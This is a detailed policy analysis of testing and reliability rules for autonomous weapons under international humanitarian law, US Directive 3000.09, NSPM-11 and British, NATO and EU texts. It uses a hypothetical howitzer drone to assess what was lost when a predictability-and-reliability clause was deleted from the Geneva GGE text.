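Article 36 requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A ministry lawyer reviewing the howitzer drone needs to know whether an operator can direct it at howitzers rather than at vehicles in general, and whether this still holds over farmland, at dusk or in snow. For a new rifle, the lawyer can answer much of this from the ammunition and range, but for the drone the answers depend on how often the software mistakes a tractor for a howitzer, which the lawyer can learn only from tests. A state that skipped the tests could still sign a review, but it would have determined little about whether using the drone would be lawful.

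Article 36 does not specify an acceptable error rate, a number of trials or a test method, so a ministry that flew its drone 69 times and one that flew it 2,995 times could both say they had complied. Each state reviews its own weapons, needs no outside approval and does not have to publish the outcome. It is also unclear when a modified weapon counts as a new one, which matters for a drone that its developers retrain every month.

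Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Human Rights Watch argued in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, that "a capability whose effects cannot be anticipated cannot be limited". This is nearly right, except that the drone's area and warheads can be limited without anticipating what it will hit. But the Protocol requires limits that protect civilians, and confining the drone to a square kilometre with a farm in it may not do that. If the weapon chooses among objects, the officer needs evidence about its choices.

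It is less clear how much evidence is required. The article bans only extreme cases, and a drone that mistakes one tractor in fifty for a howitzer is not clearly one of them.

Article 57 requires precautions in each attack, including choosing weapons with a view to sparing civilians. An officer cannot pick the less dangerous of two weapons without some idea of how often each goes wrong.

According to Human Rights Watch, all these duties presuppose that the attacker can foresee "with sufficient confidence" how a weapon will perform. The Protocol does not define sufficient confidence, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, so an officer in a hurry may lawfully act on little information. Human Rights Watch adds that an army can't excuse a lack of precautions by citing time pressure it created by choosing a faster method of attack. The briefing was about decision-support software,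 but the same reasoning would largely apply to a ministry that rushed an untested drone into service. However, Article 57 is addressed to the people planning the attack, who may have had no say in the ministry's test budget years earlier.

Among the clause's strongest critics, Russia and China are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. Customary law binds all four. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the rules on proportionality and precautions. The United States accepts the core of these rules but disputes some of the ICRC's wording. States disagree about whether customary law also requires weapon reviews. This disagreement matters less for the United States, which has reviewed its new weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol.

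### The American directive

The most detailed public rules on testing autonomous weapons are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The first version dates from 2012, when the United States became the first country to publish such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

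The directive covers more weapons than the Geneva text does. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not apply to software outside a weapon system, so it probably would not cover a program that only ranks howitzers on a screen.

Both kinds of weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic testing. The results have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

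- function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts;
- complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

"Function as anticipated" means being predictable. Designers must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that fits the harm a mistake could cause. The department's principles for AI, which the directive repeats, include "traceable" and "reliable". The directive therefore contains all four qualities in the deleted clause in some form.

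It also covers software updates. After the first operational tests, the weapon's developers must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. These rules would apply to a retrained howitzer drone, and to the old version if the army sent it to a region with different tractors.

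The directive contains no error rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't specify them. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Like "adequately" in the Geneva clause, "sufficient" and "acceptable" leave open how reliable a weapon must be, but the directive makes particular officials responsible for deciding.

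Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that testing has assessed its reliability in realistic conditions. The howitzer drone would need both approvals. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt from them. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably be exempt today, although the army would still have to test them.

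The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticised the directive for still allowing this. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive, so an army that obtained a waiver would still have to test its drone, but the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that it had.

Outsiders can't tell how often the department uses the review or the waiver. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no weapon had triggered the full review ten years after the first version. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

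The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person confirms each target. When no one does, the army has little besides the tests to rely on. One official described the directive inaccurately to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that handles requests for the senior review, called this supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

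### The order to revise it

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, the day the American delegation in Geneva asked to delete the clause. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text apparently remained in force.

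The memorandum itself already requires all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the agencies must test, evaluate, validate and verify it. The definition of reliability, performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", is close to the standard engineering one. Robustness is harder to show, because it means maintaining a level of performance, which the memorandum does not set, even "outside intended operating conditions". For the howitzer drone, those conditions would include regions and disguises that nobody had tested. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods, which the government would publish only "where appropriate".

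Neither the memorandum nor the American replacement text in Geneva three months later uses the words "predictable", "traceable" or "explainable". This may be a coincidence, since the memorandum covers far more than weapons. But the shared omission makes it seem less likely that the United States was rejecting abroad what it still wanted at home. If the revised directive also drops "traceable" and "explainable", that would be stronger evidence of a change in policy than anything American diplomats said in Geneva.

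In June the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that enemies might manipulate these weapons into hitting civilians or friendly troops. Testers would have to answer the same question for each weapon.

Congress may put some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into statute and add testing criteria. Weapons would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic", which is traceability in the British sense. The department would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it released those records, they could supply some of the error figures missing from the public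 record. The House Armed Services Committee's draft has sections on updating policy for autonomous systems and on reporting AI incidents.

Last year's defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A statute like this is harder to undo than a directive because a president cannot rescind it alone.

### The office that checks the tests

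The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of the independent checking. Congress created it in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence gun failed in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors the US government. Under Directive 3000.09, the office judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for rigorous testing and approves the plans for their operational tests.

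In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts (*Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). It had 94 employees at the time (The Washington Times, 2025), so the order cut it by about half. The office also had to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions". Read literally, that could include the tasks for autonomous weapons that come from the directive rather than from a statute, but the office's statutory duties are probably broad enough to include most of that work.

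A year later, Congress's audit office, GAO, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". POGO reports that the list of programmes under oversight became much shorter. The Arms Control Association says the latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two thirds, just as the Senate bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated.

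For the howitzer drone, which programmes the office oversees may matter more than how many staff it has. The duty to test applies whether or not the office oversees a weapon. But the office concentrates on major programmes and others that officials designate, and a cheap drone may be neither major nor designated. The service that wants the drone would then also judge its tests.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to get autonomous weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes by 1 October 2027. The main deadlines Vincent lists concern career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, not testing. That does not prove the command will neglect testing, since the existing rules would still apply.

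### British, NATO and European rules

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to military AI generally, including decision-support systems and weapons. They put into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess the ethical risks of their projects, and verify and validate their systems. The publication does not set a general error rate, and a single rate would make little sense for uses as different as target recognition and ordering spare parts.

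NATO's members, including the United States and Türkiye, agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021, before the debate in Geneva. Under the principle of reliability, AI applications need to have well-defined uses and be tested and assured for those uses throughout their lives. The principle of "explainability and traceability" requires only that applications be "appropriately" understandable, so NATO's wording is softer than the clause of 2 September. The six principles do not include predictability, which was Türkiye's main concern in Geneva.

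The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for testing high-risk AI systems, including requirements for accuracy and robustness, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act excludes these systems because defence remains largely a national responsibility within the EU. If a company sold the same recognition software for a high-risk civilian use and for the howitzer drone, only the civilian version would have to meet the act's requirements.

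### Political declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have since endorsed. Under it, states should test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and monitor systems that continue to learn after deployment. Developers of military AI should use methods, data and documentation that defence personnel can audit. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

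A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 Seoul summit's text. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its *Pathways to Action*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. *Pathways to Action* drew on recommendations from an expert commission, which wanted human responsibility built into military AI from design and testing through to use.

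The same four states were the clause's strongest critics in September. Their refusal to sign *Pathways to Action* shows that the United States had become less willing to sign even non-binding texts on military AI several months before the clause was removed. It does not show that the four states oppose tests, because *Pathways to Action* covered much more than testing.

### What Russia, China and Israel have published

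Russia gave the GGE a paper in 2023 on how its armed forces intend to develop and use weapons that use AI. The paper is about general principles, and Russia does not seem to have published test rules comparable to the American ones.

China has published more on principles than on procedures. Its 2022 working paper for the GGE described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can use reliably and suspend at any time. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers AI in general, goes further and says developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. China asked the Chair to delete these three qualities from the clause.

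Israel appears to have published no general directive on autonomous weapons. Outsiders know its rules mainly from its statements about particular systems, such as its reply to the reports about Lavender. Israel may still test as much as others, since an army can test thoroughly in secret and armies don't always follow the policies they publish.

### How the rules compare

| Text | Binding? | Does it name reliability? | Does it specify tests? | Who checks? | Who can waive or change it? |
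|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, for its parties | No | No | Each state reviews its own weapons | No waiver; a party can withdraw after a year's notice, or later if it is at war |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Within the department | Yes | Kinds of test, but no numbers | The services, the test office for some programmes, and senior officials | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review; the department can rewrite the directive |
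| White House, NSPM-11 | For US agencies | Yes | Test methods due by October 2026 | The agencies | The president |
| JSP 936 | Within the British ministry | Yes | Verification and validation, but no numbers | The ministry's own officials | The ministry |
| NATO principles | No | Yes | In general terms | Members and NATO, through their own procedures | The members together |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | It refers to safety, security and effectiveness | In general terms | Each state | Each state can withdraw its endorsement |
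| The deleted clause | No | Yes | No, but a neighbouring subparagraph covered testing | Nobody | The parties together, by consensus |

The most specific texts are those a single government can change. The Protocol is the hardest to change, and it doesn't mention testing.

### The same terms at home and in Geneva

American officials in Geneva objected to terms that their own department had used for years, and Chinese officials objected to qualities that their government recommends to AI developers everywhere. Directive 3000.09 does not contradict the American legal objection to the clause, because a state can require more of its own weapons than international law does. China's initiative is about AI in general, while its objection in Geneva was to interference in military matters.

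The directive weakens the complaint that terms like these are too unclear to use. Since 2020 the Pentagon has told its engineers to make AI traceable and reliable, and it gives a short definition of each word. The US delegation could have offered those definitions in Geneva. They might not have satisfied Russia, but they would have given negotiators a starting point that a government had already worked with.

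Supporters of an international text argue that national policies are not enough, because a government can change or waive its own policy at will, while no state can rewrite an international text alone. Recent American practice supports the first point. President Trump rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance in a single sentence of the June memorandum. Hegseth halved the test office with one order. According to Hiebert, he also told the department in January 2026 to look aggressively for "bureaucratic barriers" to AI and remove them. An official in a hurry might well count a long test programme as one of these barriers.

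The clause was only a recommendation, so a state could have ignored it without a waiver and faced criticism at most. National rules are stronger. An American officer who puts an untested weapon into service, for example, breaks the Pentagon's rules and may face consequences. Directive 3000.09 would probably do more than the clause to keep an unreliable American drone out of service.

But the directive covers only American weapons, so it does not protect American soldiers and civilians abroad from a drone that Russia or China has not tested. It also gives outsiders little to rely on when the drone is American. The White House memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States. If an American drone destroyed a farmer's tractor, the farmer could not sue over the memorandum's promise of reliable AI. The farmer could not have sued under the Geneva clause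 either, but the farmer's government could have cited the clause to Washington.

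## What does the adopted text leave unregulated?

The farmer's government could still cite other paragraphs of the Geneva text. On 2 September, Utrecht University told the GGE that neighbouring paragraphs already covered much of the substance of the four deleted terms. But it was referring to that day's draft, and negotiators kept rewriting the text for two more days.

The table gives the content of the provisions as it stood in the drafts of 2 and 3 September, which negotiators may have changed on the last night. Three later statements help show what survived. According to United Nations transcripts, Türkiye listed paragraphs that used "must" a few hours before the adoption, and the following week the Chair summarised the adopted elements for the preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch listed the main deletions. None of the three statements quotes the paragraphs on testing, bias or investigations.

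| Provision | Content in the September drafts | Evidence that it survived | Deleted term it partly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses | No use of a LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires | Türkiye listed it, as paragraph 32, among the "must" paragraphs | Predictability |
| Understanding | People can understand the weapon's expected use and anticipated effects | The Chair's summary repeats it | Predictability, explainability |
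| Testing | States test how the weapon performs in operational environments, including in simulations | Indirect: the Chair mentioned "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" | Reliability |
| Legal reviews | States review new LAWS, and existing ones after material changes | Türkiye placed legal reviews at paragraph 37 but did not mention changes | Reliability, predictability |
| Bias | States reduce bias in data and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily | Indirect, as for testing | Reliability |
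| Capabilities and limitations | People can understand what the weapon can and cannot do | Indirect: the Chair mentioned measures on accountability | Explainability |
| Investigations | States have effective internal mechanisms | Indirect, as for capabilities | Traceability |

### Predictability

Of the qualities the clause covered, predictability lost the least protection. The ban in paragraph 32 is stronger than the clause was, because it uses "must" and restates existing law. But it covers only extreme cases, while the clause called on states to do more than narrowly avoid a ban. An officer who knows roughly how often the howitzer drone goes wrong can anticipate its effects to some extent, so the ban may not apply even if the drone is erratic.

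Israel also wanted to strike "anticipated" from paragraph 32. If it succeeded on the last night, the paragraph would ban only uses whose effects nobody can limit. Türkiye's list shows that the paragraph was still in the text that evening, but not whether it still contained "anticipated".

The recommendation on understanding covers more of the weapons that are neither banned nor predictable. In the draft of 3 September, the Chair changed its wording so that states would ensure that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. His later summary bases all the risk mitigation measures on this idea and applies it "in different circumstances". A state that understands how its drone behaves in the desert but not in a city has therefore not done what the text recommends for using it in a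 city.

Stop Killer Robots argued in March that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It suggested putting the four terms in the paragraph on understanding if the Chair did not restore them elsewhere. A government could still use this argument to claim that the adopted text implies part of the removed clause. The argument is strongest for predictability, since nobody can understand the effects of a drone that behaves erratically.

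It also matters who can understand the weapon. A drone's effects "can be understood" in one sense if a ministry engineer can explain how it will behave in a city, even if the officer launching it cannot. The draft of 2 September dealt with this separately by calling for guidance and training for people in the chain of command. Britain wanted that sentence to mention operators specifically.

### Reliability and the "realistic" tests

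How far the text addresses reliability depends largely on its testing paragraph. The July draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", in the ICRC's words. Delegations disagreed about "realistic" and "variable", and by 2 September the Chair's suggestions had dropped both words. Introducing the paragraph, the Chair said that delegations seemed to agree on the importance of testing but still had questions about its scope and methodology, according to the United Nations transcript.

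Several delegations wanted the word "realistic" restored. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Australia said realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Mexico thought tests had to reflect the unpredictability of real combat because of algorithmic bias and the systems' cognitive limitations. Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

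Utrecht University was more concerned about the loss of "variable". It said that without the word, the paragraph would allow tests in a limited range of environments that do not reflect how the army actually uses the weapon. It proposed the wording "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible testing method. Mexico could also accept a reference to representativeness, which the ICRC had suggested.

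"Realistic" concerns how closely a test resembles war, while "variable" concerns how many kinds of conditions the tests include. A desert trial with real howitzers, heat haze and jamming is very realistic, but it shows little about how a weapon would perform in city streets. A state could satisfy a requirement for "realistic" tests with desert trials alone, but the word "variable" or "representative" would give others a reason to ask about cities.

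Britain and Spain preferred looser wording. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. Spain would have accepted "conducting testing and evaluation". Britain's point is reasonable, since a ministry that has flown a drone thousands of times over the right terrain may not need a simulator. But Utrecht University's wording would also have allowed for that, while still linking the tests to where the weapon would be used.

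Neither the Chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions whether the adjectives returned, but Human Rights Watch reports that references to reliability disappeared. If so, the text also omits the American proposal for testing "to assess the reliability" of these weapons.

A paragraph on testing also cannot fully replace a clause on reliability, because a state can test a weapon thoroughly without making it reliable. Suppose the ministry tests its drone thoroughly and finds that it attacks the wrong object on one flight in ten. The ministry understands the result, but the clause would also have asked it to improve the drone or confine it to uses in which it was reliable. Under the adopted text, whether it must do either depends mainly on the rules of IHL and the measures for human control. In the draft of 2 September, those measures included one on the system's stability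 and performance.

The paragraphs on bias help with one cause of unreliability. If the training images include many tractors but few delivery vans, the state should correct the imbalance. Ukraine wanted these paragraphs to use "must", arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions an attacker already has to take. But a drone trained on perfectly balanced data can still fail in fog or over a camouflaged gun, for reasons other than bias.

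### Reviews after an update

The text could apply to a changed weapon mainly through legal reviews. The 2 September draft had separate subparagraphs for new and modified LAWS, and Russia asked the Chair to delete the one on modified LAWS. Ukraine defended it as an important safeguard. Britain proposed a review when a change has a "material impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Earlier drafts had used "significant" and "substantial", and Stop Killer Robots had warned in March that "significant" invited permissive readings. On 3 September the Chair chose "material" because he thought "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

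The new word does not remove the main difficulty, because developers who retrain a neural network can often find out whether the change is material only by testing it. A state that assumes an update is minor and skips the tests may never learn that it should have reviewed the weapon. The subparagraph would have been more useful if it had asked states to test every update and review the material ones.

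The subparagraph also applies only to changes to the weapon itself, so moving the same drone from the desert to a city would not count. The recommendation that people be able to understand the weapon's effects "in different circumstances" covers such a move better than the paragraph on reviews does.

### Explainability and traceability

The surviving paragraphs on understanding and on capabilities and limitations partly cover explainability, but only for the weapon in general. An officer may know that a drone often makes mistakes at dusk even though no one can explain why it attacked a particular van. The removed clause could have covered explanations of individual attacks, at least until the Chair dropped "explainable" on 3 September.

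The changes weakened traceability the most. The Chair shortened the paragraph on investigations to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters" and did not add Utrecht University's sentence on operational logs. He also mentioned no duty to keep records in his later summary.

The paragraph on investigations may not have survived, because Russia had asked the Chair to delete it, but the paragraph numbers suggest that it did. In the draft of 3 September, investigations were in paragraph 46, and the elements ended with paragraph 47, on taking them into account in design, development and use. By the evening of 4 September, Türkiye was citing the recommendations as paragraph 46, so negotiators had apparently cut or merged two paragraphs. One came before legal reviews, which had moved up one place. The other was probably the old paragraph 47, since Human Rights Watch reports that references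 to design and development disappeared. If so, investigations survived as paragraph 45.

Removing the references to design makes the loss of traceability worse, because designers have to plan for record-keeping from the start. In its description of a March event listed by UNODA, SIPRI made the related point that states specify how people and machines will interact, and carry out assurance, when they buy weapons.

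### Gaps the clause would have left anyway

The deletion therefore removed the aim that a weapon should *be* reliable, the possibility of asking for explanations of individual attacks, and any general expectation of records. Other gaps would have remained even if every word of the July clause had survived:

- **A performance standard.** The clause contained no error rate and no number of trials.
- **Independent checking.** A ministry could have tested its own drone and approved the result.
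- **Disclosure.** The draft of 2 September encouraged states to exchange practice on legal reviews voluntarily. Britain valued this as a way to build international confidence, but a state can describe its procedures without revealing that a drone failed.
- **Retesting.** A state would have had to infer from "reliable" that an updated drone needs new tests.
- **Enforcement.** Nobody had the task of checking whether states followed the recommendations.

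The removed clause also did not cover software that only ranks targets for human users. The adopted wording may narrow this gap slightly. Sari writes on EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, it could require states party to Additional Protocol I to review sensors and analytical engines that can feed into an autonomous attack, but finds it unclear whether negotiators intended this.

The ICRC was more concerned about what such weapons may attack. In August it asked states to ban LAWS that people trigger by their presence, and to limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. An earlier draft had included the second limit. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. However reliably a drone recognised the bus, it would still hit civilians. Neither the Chair nor Human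 Rights Watch reported that negotiators had added either limit.

The adopted text also leaves transfers unregulated. On 3 September, Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address the risk of these weapons reaching the wrong hands, and India raised the same concern. The removed clause would have helped only if "traceable" meant, as India interpreted it, knowing where a weapon is.

The final text was narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL, which matters if police later acquire autonomous weapons. In policing, international human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC thinks anti-personnel autonomous weapons probably could not meet that standard. Keeping the predictability and reliability clause would not have filled this gap, which comes from a separate deletion.

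### From desert trials to a city

Suppose a state tests the howitzer drone in a desert, where it completes 299 flights without attacking the wrong object. Developers then retrain its network to recognise guns under nets. The army sends the new version to a city where the enemy has parked howitzers between apartment blocks, and the drone destroys a delivery van. The table compares the adopted text with the July version of the clause, which had all four terms.

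| Step | Adopted text | What the clause would have added | What neither text covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert trials | Test the drone, review its legality, and make its effects understandable | The drone should be adequately predictable and reliable | How many flights, what error rate, who checks |
| Retraining | Review the drone again if the change is material, assuming that provision survived | The new version should still be predictable and reliable, with a record of what changed | Repeating the trials |
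| Move to the city | Make its effects there understandable; keep human control; do not use it if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects | The drone should be adequately reliable in the city too | Urban trials before the first mission |
| Strike on the van | Investigate, assuming that paragraph survived; ensure accountability | Records and an explanation of why the drone chose the van | Telling other states or the van's owner |

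The adopted text does apply to the most dangerous step, moving the drone to the city. The desert trials included hardly any vans. If the new version mistakes one van in 500 for a howitzer and passes 400 vans on a mission, it has about a 55% chance of making at least one such mistake, assuming the errors are independent. A state that sends the drone without finding out this risk has not made the drone's effects understandable, so it falls short of both texts. The officer might also break the existing rule on precautions.

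If the ministry tests the drone in a city and discovers the problem, the officer can cancel the mission or limit it to a street without vans. The clause would also have given the ministry a reason to fix the drone before offering it to an officer. But a conscientious ministry would probably fix it anyway, and a careless one could ignore the clause because it was only a recommendation.

The difference is greater after the strike. Without records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the retraining caused the mistake or whether the officer had sent the drone outside its permitted area. The state could investigate sincerely under the adopted text and still learn very little. The clause would not have guaranteed good records, but a state without them would have failed to follow a specific recommendation.

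### How serious is the loss?

States that see the adopted text as the starting point for future rules have reason to regard the loss as serious. In November the Review Conference tasked states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). If those negotiations begin with the adopted elements, supporters of the four terms will have to persuade everyone to add them, whereas opponents would have had to persuade everyone to remove the clause if it had survived. A government could also argue later that negotiators deliberately left these qualities out, which would weaken any attempt to interpret the paragraph on understanding as including them.

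Removing the clause may have been only a slight loss, because it was non-binding, had no definitions and left every threshold to the state. Several delegations also expected to revise the text later. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Norway said that states would have to "debug" and improve it, and Chile called it "a basis, not an arrival point". But they were speaking about a draft that still contained the clause, and Norway had warned against weakening it further. Human Rights Watch's view is better evidence, because the organization knew about the deletions and still considered the final text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

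Løvold describes the new mandate as having no clear content and no settled legal status. This makes the effect of removing the clause less certain, because states may never turn the elements into binding rules, or may start from a different text.

The loss of predictability is fairly slight because other paragraphs cover enough of it. How much the loss of reliability matters depends largely on whether the testing paragraph leads states to test a weapon in the conditions in which they will use it. Traceability is the most serious loss because the remaining text has no good substitute for it. Negotiators could make up for much of this loss by adding Utrecht University's sentence on operational logs, which wouldn't require them to agree on a definition of "traceable".
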